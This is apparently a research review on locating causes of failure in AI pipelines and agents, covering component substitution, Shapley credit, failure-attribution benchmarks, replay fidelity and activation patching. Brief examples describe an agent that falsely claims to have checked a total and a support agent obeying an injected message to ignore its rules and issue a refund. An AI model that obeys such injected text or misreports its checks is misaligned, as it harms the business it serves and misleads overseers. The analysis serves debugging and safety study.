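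The bottleneck moves after a fix. Once reading is perfect, search becomes the bottleneck, and perfecting search adds 27 points instead of 16.2 because fewer of the runs it rescues go wrong later. Search becomes the weaker stage as soon as reading's success rate passes 70%. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found a milder shift between two sizes of language model that use tools to solve GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the model with 4 billion parameters (trained values), perfecting the computation could add 37.1 points and cleaning up the evidence only 0.4. For the model with 32 billion, computation was still the main limit, with 17.6 points to gain, but cleaning up the evidence could now add 4.0.

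Substitution measures the most that the system could gain from improving a component, which may be a poor guide to what a month of work on it would achieve. In the example, perfect reading improves the system six times as much as perfect writing. But if a month's work raises any one stage's success rate by ten points, the system gains 6.3 points from reading, 5.4 from search and 4.2 from writing.

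### Dividing the credit

The number of points attributed to search, out of the 62.2, depends on the order in which the parts are repaired. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, removes the need to choose an order by averaging each part's contribution over all of them.

| Order of repair | Search | Reading | Writing |
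|---|---|---|---|
| Search, reading, writing | 16.2 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Search, writing, reading | 16.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Reading, search, writing | 27.0 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| Reading, writing, search | 30.0 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| Writing, search, reading | 18.0 | 40.0 | 4.2 |
| Writing, reading, search | 30.0 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22.9 | 32.4 | 6.9 |

Every row adds up to 62.2, so the averages do too. In a pipeline like this one, each stage where a run fails gets an equal share of the credit for rescuing that run.

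For n components, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of components that excludes i, |S| is the number of components in it, and v(S) is the system's success rate when those components are repaired. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied it to agents, which are language models that act over many steps. Their agents had four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small model, Llama 3 8B, ran every module by default, and the researchers swapped in the model under test for every possible subset. That takes 16 combinations for four modules, and each further module doubles the number.

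A component's credit can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and −0.057 on GSM8K. The agent solved 24% of 100 GSM8K problems with all five components and 43% with only tool use, reasoning and reflection, the best combination. The 43% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 32 results on only 100 problems. The combinations' own scores are a better guide to what to build than Shapley values, which average over many systems that nobody intends to use. For example, memory had a small positive Shapley value on GSM8K, but adding it to the best three components brought no improvement.

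A design that needs fewer runs repairs the stages one after another in a fixed order. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) tested a model that had to recall facts, reason from them and compose an answer. It compared the model working alone, the model given the relevant facts, and the model given both the facts and the conclusions. The difference between each setting and the next is the gain from one more repair, but that gain could differ if the stages were repaired in another order.

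### Captions corrected by people

Replacing a part with a perfect one requires its correct output, which a stronger model can sometimes approximate well. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), a strong model described visual puzzles in words and a weaker one solved them from the descriptions. The pair did almost as well as the strong model alone, which suggests that the weaker model's main difficulty was seeing the puzzles correctly.

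In an early experiment that predates current language models, people supplied the corrections. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which could not see the picture, turned the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the picture.

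Paid online workers corrected each component's output on 1,000 photographs. They added and removed words in the detector's list, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and workers judged the final caption.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
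| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to. Fixing the reranker could help only with the 80.8% of photographs that had at least one acceptable caption among the ten. Fixing the language helped little because most captions with bad language had other faults too, like the runs with two failures in the invented pipeline.

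Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed a wrong word, "computer", from the detector's list. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting the detector's nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting only its verbs lowered the share to 57.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. The detector was already more precise with verbs than with nouns, and the language model often failed to form a sensible sentence with the corrected verbs.

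The ranking is weaker because the three corrections were not equally close to perfect. Workers deleted bad captions from the language model's output but wrote no good ones, so 59.3% probably understates what a better language model could do. The reranker's gain may be overstated, because people chose its captions and the other people who judged them may have shared their taste. The components didn't necessarily fail independently, even though the three single gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. A better reranker can make up for a detector error by choosing another caption, so either fix may rescue the same photograph, which then counts twice in the sum. Photographs that need two fixes at once count in none of the single gains, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

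### Supplying the plan and planting mistakes

A long task is like a pipeline with many identical stages. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after about ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible, then tests whether accuracy stays constant from step to step.

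A model that fails partway through a long task may have a bad plan, lack knowledge, or make mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and the knowledge so that only execution could fail. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within the first 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

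The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake could not spoil every later score. Accuracy still fell during the run, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy was wrong for these models. The drop could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it, which happen together in ordinary runs.

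Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of a model's earlier errors by editing the conversation history. They kept the length fixed and varied the share of wrong answers planted among the model's earlier replies. After 100 turns of entirely correct answers, accuracy was still below its starting level, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, so the errors had a separate effect, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Length had almost no effect at 100 turns on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

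The researchers also removed the suspected cause by hiding older turns from a model, and it stayed accurate for longer, which matches the earlier result. This remedy suits the task unusually well because the model only needs to remember the latest total. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition at all, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training made them less likely to continue a pattern or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

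Splitting execution into smaller parts did not identify a single faulty part. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did either one alone, so testing each operation separately would not have revealed a problem. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

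The task is artificial, and failures in real work are harder to classify. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. These judgments were subjective, and nobody intervened in the logged runs to test them, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted errors.

### Corrected and inherited code

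A programming agent that fixes one bug after another also builds on its own earlier mistakes. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects later fixes by replacing the agent's earlier code with correct code. It used 100 chains of real bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects, in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. In the corrected condition, the agent starts each bug from a repository (the project's stored code) that contains the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, it starts from the repository as its own earlier attempts left it.

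Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from corrected repositories and 36.5% when they started from inherited ones, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context. The results for GPT-5.5 by position in the chain show where the loss occurs.

| Starting repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

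The first bug is a control, because the two conditions are identical until the agent has changed something. The corrected row also rules out the explanation that later bugs are harder. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation too, because the average rose only from 36.5% to 36.9% when agents kept their full conversation from one bug to the next, although GPT-5.5 gained about 5 points.

Jin and colleagues call a failure a *chain error* if the agent fixes the same bug when it starts from the corrected repository. With the simplest context management, 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs were chain errors. They say the inherited code clearly caused these failures, but that claim is too strong for any single case because an agent's results vary from run to run. On another attempt from the corrected repository, the agent would probably have failed to fix some of the 318 bugs.

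Other features of the design probably widen the gap. The researchers kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from corrected repositories. This sensibly excluded hopeless bugs, but it selected for success in only one condition. The corrected repositories also contained the developers' tests for earlier bugs, so they provided extra information as well as better code.

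The way fixes are graded may also affect the results. In the inherited condition, agents fixed about 22% of third bugs and completed 17% of chains, so most successes on a third bug came in chains with no failures. Damage from a bad fix could explain this, but so could the grading. Each bug comes with a list of older tests that must keep passing, and the list may include tests for the previous bugs. If so, an agent that missed the first bug would fail the second even if it fixed the second correctly.

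The developers' fixes sometimes went beyond the bug report. In one chain, the developers changed five files but the agent changed only the two named in the report, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing. When the researchers could trace a chain error to a single file, earlier fixes that did too little outnumbered those that did too much by about nine to one. The gap between the two conditions therefore measures the effect of starting from the agent's code instead of the developers', and only part of it comes from mistakes that a more careful agent would have avoided.

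### What can mislead

Replacing a component with a perfect one may not improve the system if a later component uses its output badly. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) studied an investment agent that used no language model and traded in a simulated market, which switched between hidden phases such as boom and crisis. One component detected the phase, a second generated scenarios of future returns, and a third chose the investments. The detector was poor, yet replacing its output with the true phase changed the agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by only 0.04 ± 0.15. The scenario generator reproduced just 29% of the true difference in average returns between boom and crisis. Replacing its scenarios with ones drawn from clean history raised the ratio from 0.47 to 1.14.

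Alzahrani therefore counts a gain as evidence of a bottleneck but leaves open why a perfect detector produced no gain. Answering that would require testing the perfect detector again with the generator repaired, which he did not do. Limiting the system's choices can also hide a gain. Knowing the phase perfectly was worth 0.07 ± 0.08 when the simulated investor could only switch between two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when it could hold a different mix in each phase.

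Perfect inputs can also be unlike anything the next stage has received before. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for agents that research difficult questions, gave models every relevant document at once. Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of questions correctly, but 50 of its errors occurred because the documents exceeded the amount of text it could take in. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% correctly with a standard keyword search and 93.49% when given the documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* presents this gain as a sign of how much the search tool matters, but the model also no longer had to decide what to search for, so the gain combines the two effects.

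A model can do worse with part of the correct evidence than with none of it. On one task in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 36.9% when it was given part of the correct evidence, but rose to 70.0% when it was given all of it. Anyone who had tested only partial evidence would have concluded that missing evidence was not the problem.

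A perfect replacement part can leak the answer. To imitate perfect search, *CoSearch* (2026) moves any retrieved document that contains the correct answer to the top of the results. No real search engine could rank documents this way, and a model may improve just by copying the answer from the first result. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It gave programming agents five kinds of perfect information about a bug, and a test that reproduces the bug helped most, ahead of details such as where to edit the code. But the benchmark uses that same test to grade the agent, which can keep editing until it passes. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with information that a stronger model had worked out itself, and found the same order of usefulness. This supports the ranking, but the size of the gain from the leaked test remains doubtful.

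Finally, stages can become tuned to each other's errors. Suppose a speech recogniser always writes "four" for "for", and the next stage has learned to read "four" as "for". A perfect transcript would make that stage misread every real "four". Retraining the later stage on the corrected outputs before measuring again is often worthwhile, but it may not be enough. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that an improved model can make the whole system worse even after the later models are retrained, and found such cases in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

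## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and the step that looks wrong often just carries out an earlier mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier. Blocking that refund would not make the agent any less likely to obey the next message of this kind.

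If correcting a step in a failed run and re-running the rest makes the run succeed, that step is a *decisive error*. A run can contain several, and by convention the earliest is the root cause. Much of the research on this problem asks a language model to find the step by reading the log, without testing the correction in a re-run.

### Reading the transcript

The best-known benchmark for this task, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and a language model then tries to name the same step. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve the section it searches. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best accuracy in the original 2025 results as 14.2%.

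In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved the prompt by numbering the steps in the log and reminding the judge of the guidance the annotators had followed. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built part of the benchmark rose from 6% to 24%. *DeFA* (2026) tested the step-by-step approach with three models on all 184 runs. The models found the exact step in 27.2%, 22.3% and 23.4% of runs, and came within three steps about 60% of the time. A judge can therefore often find the right part of a log, but it can't yet reliably identify which step to fix.

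Uncertain labels explain some of the models' poor results. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain runs, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistakes. In five, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. The sample is small, and the reviewers were arguing for a method that needs no labels, but the benchmark's annotators had also reported being unsure about 15–30% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that such limitations largely explain why models had seemed so bad at the task.

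*Who&When Pro* creates failures deliberately, so the location of each error is known. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error and records the failure that follows. The benchmark has 12,326 such runs, and they cover text, images and video, according to *CatchBench* (2026).

But injected errors may be easier to spot than errors the agent makes itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found evidence of this on AFTraj, another benchmark, which mixes injected and natural errors. A classifier that reads one turn at a time, and so cannot follow how an error develops, scored as well as GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones.

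### An invented example with 40 re-runs per arm

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales from several spreadsheets and gets the total wrong. At step 9, it copies a figure from the wrong column. At step 14, it falsely claims to have checked the total. An engineer restores the run at one of these steps, either edits the step or leaves it alone, and lets the agent continue to the end. For each step, the engineer does 40 re-runs with the edit and 40 without it.

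| Arm | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Step 9 corrected (right figure) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Step 14 corrected (check carried out) | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Harmless edit at step 9 (reworded, same wrong figure) | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |

The agent succeeds in 15% of unedited re-runs, so the original failure was partly bad luck. An engineer who made a useless correction and re-ran the agent three times would still have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of seeing at least one success. Comparing the 65% success rate of the corrected re-runs with the original failure would credit the correction with 65 percentage points, when it added only 50.

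The harmless edit tests whether any change to step 9 would have helped. An edit might help by breaking a repetitive pattern, or because the engineer writes more clearly than the agent. Rewording the step produced only one more success than leaving it alone, so the correct figure must account for nearly all the improvement. Supplying that figure raised the success rate 47.5 percentage points above the harmless edit's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 66. If the harmless edit had reached 60%, the engineer should have concluded that almost any interruption rescues the run.

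Step 14 needs its own unedited and harmless arms, because an agent that resumes from a later step has fewer chances to notice its mistake. We assume both come out near 15%.

### When two steps qualify

Steps 9 and 14 are both decisive errors, and by convention step 9 is the root cause. The five-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. But the convention doesn't show how the two mistakes are related. The agent may have noted at step 9 that it had verified the figure and skipped the later check for that reason, which would make step 14 a consequence of step 9. Or the agent may habitually claim to have made checks that it hasn't. In that case, step 9 is the root cause only because it came first, and the run failed because two independent mistakes coincided, like the two half doses in the poisoning example.

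The engineer can tell these apart by looking at step 14 in the 40 re-runs with step 9 corrected. If the agent now makes the check, the error at step 9 caused the omission. If the agent still skips the check but usually gets the right total, skipping it is a separate fault. The agent will miss the next wrong figure too, so fixing this fault may prevent more failures than fixing the column.

Ma and colleagues found that, in real runs, any one of several edits could fix the same failure, which is one reason they doubt that a failure can be attributed to a single step.

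The definition of a decisive error has two other problems. If either of two mistakes is enough to make a run fail, the run has no decisive error, because correcting one still leaves the other. The definition also needs to limit corrections to what the agent could have known at the time. Otherwise, someone who knows the answer could rescue almost any run by writing it into step 1.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

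Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests a suspected step without anyone having to write a correction. It keeps the recorded steps before that one, then has the same agent make the decision again and continue to the end of the run, repeating this many times. If many of the reruns avoid the bad outcome, the step may have mattered.

But redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. Suppose the outcome depends only on step 5, where the agent chooses wrongly half the time. Redrawing step 5 rescues half the failed runs, but so does redrawing step 2, because the agent then gets another try at step 5. Choosing the earliest step with an effect would therefore pick the first step of nearly every run. Shah instead chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which is the last point where deciding again could still save the run.

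Causal Agent Replay can also use Shapley values to divide the blame between steps. In one simulated test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points to divide between them. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so it produces the full 91-point drop, while redrawing only the later step produces a 70-point drop. These drops add up to 161 points because much of the effect is counted twice. The exact Shapley value of each step is 45.5 points, and Shah's estimates were 44 and 45.

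Shah tested the method on simulated models like this one, where the cause is known. These tests show that the calculations work under the method's assumptions, but not how well the method locates errors in real agents' runs.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimated an agent's chance of success from successive points in a failed run on a real programming task and looked for the step where that chance fell most. The fall at a step is the difference in success rate between re-runs that redraw the step and re-runs that keep it. Both kinds redraw everything afterwards, so in the example above only step 5 would show a fall.

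The researchers applied this to 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with an average of 331 re-runs each. They also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest fall in the chance of success. Of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested with extra re-runs, 64 showed no fall. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did little better than the models. The chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels.

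These results don't show that two-thirds of the marked steps were harmless. With 16 re-runs on each side of a step, a real fall from 50% to 40% would look like no fall about one time in three. A more basic problem is that redrawing compares a step with what the agent usually does, while a decisive error depends on what a correct step would have done. Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet example picks the wrong column 90% of the time. Redrawing step 9 would then succeed in 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20% of re-runs, only 5 points more than keeping the mistake, whereas correcting it would add 50 points. A judge that marked step 9 would be right about the mistake, but Shen and colleagues' measure would show almost no fall.

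The measure is more useful for deciding when to abandon a run than for repairing the agent. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting once a fresh attempt was worth more than continuing raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge labeled as the error lowered it by 3 to 8 points. For repairs, the steps the agent gets wrong every time may matter most, and finding those requires a correction.

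### Testing a proposed correction

CausalFlow and DoVer both use a language model to write the correction, but they test whether it worked in different ways. CausalFlow tries three replacements for each step of a failed run and counts the step as a cause if any of them leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four benchmarks.

Many of those repairs were only predicted to succeed. The researchers re-ran the corrected programs on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, but used a language model to predict the outcomes on two benchmarks that require web searches. For GSM8K, the main text says the outcomes were predicted, while an appendix says they came from execution. Execution therefore clearly supports only the 201 repairs on MBPP, and the published counts for that benchmark are inconsistent, since the 523 successes and 488 failures add up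 to more than the 947 tasks. The researchers also checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each web benchmark and judged 90.9% correct on one and 86.2% on the other.

The repair prompts also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard, one of the web benchmarks, by 21 points from 21.9%. A replacement step that works because its writer knew the answer doesn't show that the original step caused the failure.

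A run can be repaired without finding the faulty step. On MBPP, CausalFlow fixed 41.2% of failures. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, fixed 80.3%, though it made larger changes.

DoVer tests a judge's guess about which step went wrong. Ma and colleagues applied it mainly to Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. DoVer divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each. It then edits the plan or the directing agent's instruction and re-runs the system from that point three times. A guess counts as validated if at least two re-runs succeed, and as refuted if at least two follow the edit but the system gets little or no further. If the agents don't carry out the edit, the result is usually inconclusive.

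| Source of tasks | Attempts edited | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, in Who&When | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, in Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Keeping "inconclusive" separate from "refuted" prevents the common error of rejecting a guess when the agent could not carry out the suggested fix. In one run, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. The re-run failed, but this was not evidence against the guess. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved this case and two others that had been inconclusive. In another run, the judge guessed that the agent had failed because it did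 not find a file. The agent had already opened the file, and opening it again did not help, so that guess was refuted.

The validated guesses are harder to interpret without unedited re-runs from the same points. If such re-runs succeeded 15% of the time, an edit that made no difference would pass the two-out-of-three test 6% of the time, and if they succeeded 30% of the time, it would pass 22% of the time. Ma and colleagues did compare DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it or continue the run, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. But these methods act at the end of a run, so they don't show how often the agents would have recovered by resuming from the suspected step without an edit.

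### Whether the restored run is the same run

Re-running a step requires restoring the system, and a list of messages isn't enough to do that. Ma and colleagues therefore could not use the logs published with Who&When and collected new failures instead. Even a snapshot that looks complete may leave something out.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should measure how faithfully they have restored a run. They distinguish the agent's *history*, the text it can see, from the *executable state*, which includes its files, its databases and the running program's source of random numbers. To test whether something in the history caused a failure, researchers should hold the executable state fixed, change only the history and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change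 the history, each with precedents.

| Change | What it tests | A precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the errors in the history | Whether past errors cause later failures | Repairing a chatbot's stored memories, then continuing the conversation |
| Attribute the same text to another source | Whether it matters who wrote it | Models openly corrected a wrong claim more often, by 23 to 93 points, when it no longer appeared as their own thought |
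| Substitute harmless or idealised text of the same length | Whether the content matters, apart from its length | Invented cooperative rounds in a repeated game raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% |
| Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary | Whether the insertion is enough to change behaviour | Continuing tasks with either a new summary of the history or a less condensed version |

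The planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task are another precedent for inserting errors.

Changing only an agent's history can leave it inconsistent with the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its history leaves the agent looking for a file that no longer exists. Such a test measures only the effect of seeing the mistake. To measure the mistake's whole effect, researchers have to restart the run from before the deletion or restore the file as well, similar to how ChainSWE replaced the code that agents had inherited from their own earlier fixes.

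Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tested whether a run restored from a snapshot continues the same way as the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. They took snapshots in 24 different states and let each original run continue. They then restored each snapshot in a new process with the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The restored data matched the original exactly, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

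The snapshot did not record the live run's position in its random sequence. The restored process started the sequence from the beginning, so tools failed at different calls. At the two failure rates, the runs differed in 38% and 83% of states, close to the 45% and 84% expected if their random draws had been unrelated. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run at both rates.

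Comparing the restored run with the live one revealed the fault. Comparing it with a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded step from the start would also have revealed it, since the rebuilt runs matched the live ones in all 24 states. Two obvious checks would have missed it. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final result never differed because the script retried every failed call until it worked.

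In the spreadsheet example, a fault like this would not invalidate the comparison between correcting step 9 and leaving it alone, as long as both arms started from the same snapshot. But the engineer could no longer be sure the result applied to the failed run.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should show what happens when that thing is removed, replaced or attributed to another source. Unless replay is exact, this requires repeated re-runs. The person making the claim could instead estimate the cause with a method that takes less compute, if they have validated that method on a representative set of cases tested by intervention and reported its error.

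The other requirement is a *replay certificate*, which measures how closely restored runs match unedited live ones. To support a claim about one exact sequence of events, the two runs must match exactly when they use the same random draws. For a claim about success rates, the rates only need to agree within a margin chosen in advance. In both cases, researchers should also show that their check would detect a real difference.

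Reproducing a run's output exactly may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seeds to one such service, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original text, while all 34 did on a system they controlled. The sample is tiny, but engineers using hosted models should probably plan to compare success rates rather than exact outputs.

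Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither measurement in their paper applies the full standard. The snapshot test involved no language model, so it doesn't show whether such mismatches change a real agent's behaviour. It also used their own snapshot software, and restoring the random sequence doesn't prove that nothing else was missing. In a second environment, AppWorld, all 25 restored copies matched, although an earlier attempt had silently failed to restore the saved data.

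The figures of 9 and 20 come from a version of the test that the researchers added after seeing the first results. The original version used one seed for every state and found mismatches in 18 and 24. They later made the smaller figures the main result because the single seed had produced only four distinct random sequences across the 24 states. That is a reasonable justification, and the change made the finding less dramatic.

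Their other measurement shows how someone can misread a log even when the labels are accurate. In a set of safety tests, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed malicious text that had reached the agent through an online service. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the text that way, so the high share is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to text from services. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

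Strict checks also limit which failures researchers can study. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands of 94 runs and compared the output and files after every step. They kept the 70 runs that matched throughout and discarded the other 24, which printed values that changed between executions. Their findings may therefore not apply to agents working in less predictable environments.

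## Testing causes inside the network

An agent's log contains the text that the agent read and wrote, but not the calculations that produced what it wrote. Researchers can look for causes in those calculations too. This is easier in one respect than rerunning an agent, which requires restoring its files, tools and random draws. A network's internal values depend only on its input and trained weights, so researchers can save every value, change one, and repeat the rest of the calculation.

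Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Its *attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's, and its *MLP layer* processes each position separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

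### Reading, removing and copying activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input, such as its language, from a network's activations. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. But the network may not use that information, so a working probe shows only a correlation.

Researchers can ablate a component of a network, for example by setting its output to zero. But most components carry several kinds of information, and an ablation removes them all at once.

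*Activation patching* is more selective. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation copied from the Louvre run moves the model's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so neither the language nor the topic can explain the change. Copying from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the prompt's language.

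### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Of the two runs, the clean one shows the behaviour of interest and the corrupted one does not. Researchers can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see if the behaviour returns, or a corrupted activation into the clean run to see if it disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests, and show why with two small circuits. In the first, component C switches on if A and B are both on (an AND gate), and in the second, if at least one of them is on (an OR gate). In both circuits, all three components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

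| Change | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | C stays off | C comes on |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | C goes off | C stays on |

Restoring A tests whether A alone is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In the AND gate it isn't, because B is still off. Corrupting A tests whether A is necessary for the behaviour, and in the OR gate it isn't, because B is still on. An investigator who ran only one of these tests on each component would miss both A and B in one of the two circuits.

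If a correct answer requires both components A and B, a fault in either is enough to cause a failure. When both are faulty, repairing only one at a time in the failing run won't fix the failure, but breaking either one in a working run will cause a failure, which shows that both are necessary.

Restoring a late component can also hide the earlier ones it depends on. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean value already reflects the head's contribution. Someone who tested only the neuron could mistake the last step of the calculation for the origin.

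Patches usually have partial effects, so researchers report the share of the effect restored:

share restored = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m is some measure of the behaviour. A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the behaviour fully. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which a model names Seattle as the city of the Space Needle with probability 0.923, or 0.001 when they scramble the landmark's name. A patch that raised the probability to 0.462 would restore half the effect.

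The share depends on the choice of m. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to use the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers as m, because each component adds to it in roughly the same way whatever the others do.

### A readable feature that did not cause the failure

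*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies a failure that appears and then disappears during training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the Pythia models, which are openly available with many saved checkpoints, give the repeated name a higher score than the correct one. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, when chance would give 50%. It later recovered almost completely. At the worst checkpoint, the model's top choice was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so the failure concerns only how it ranked the two names.

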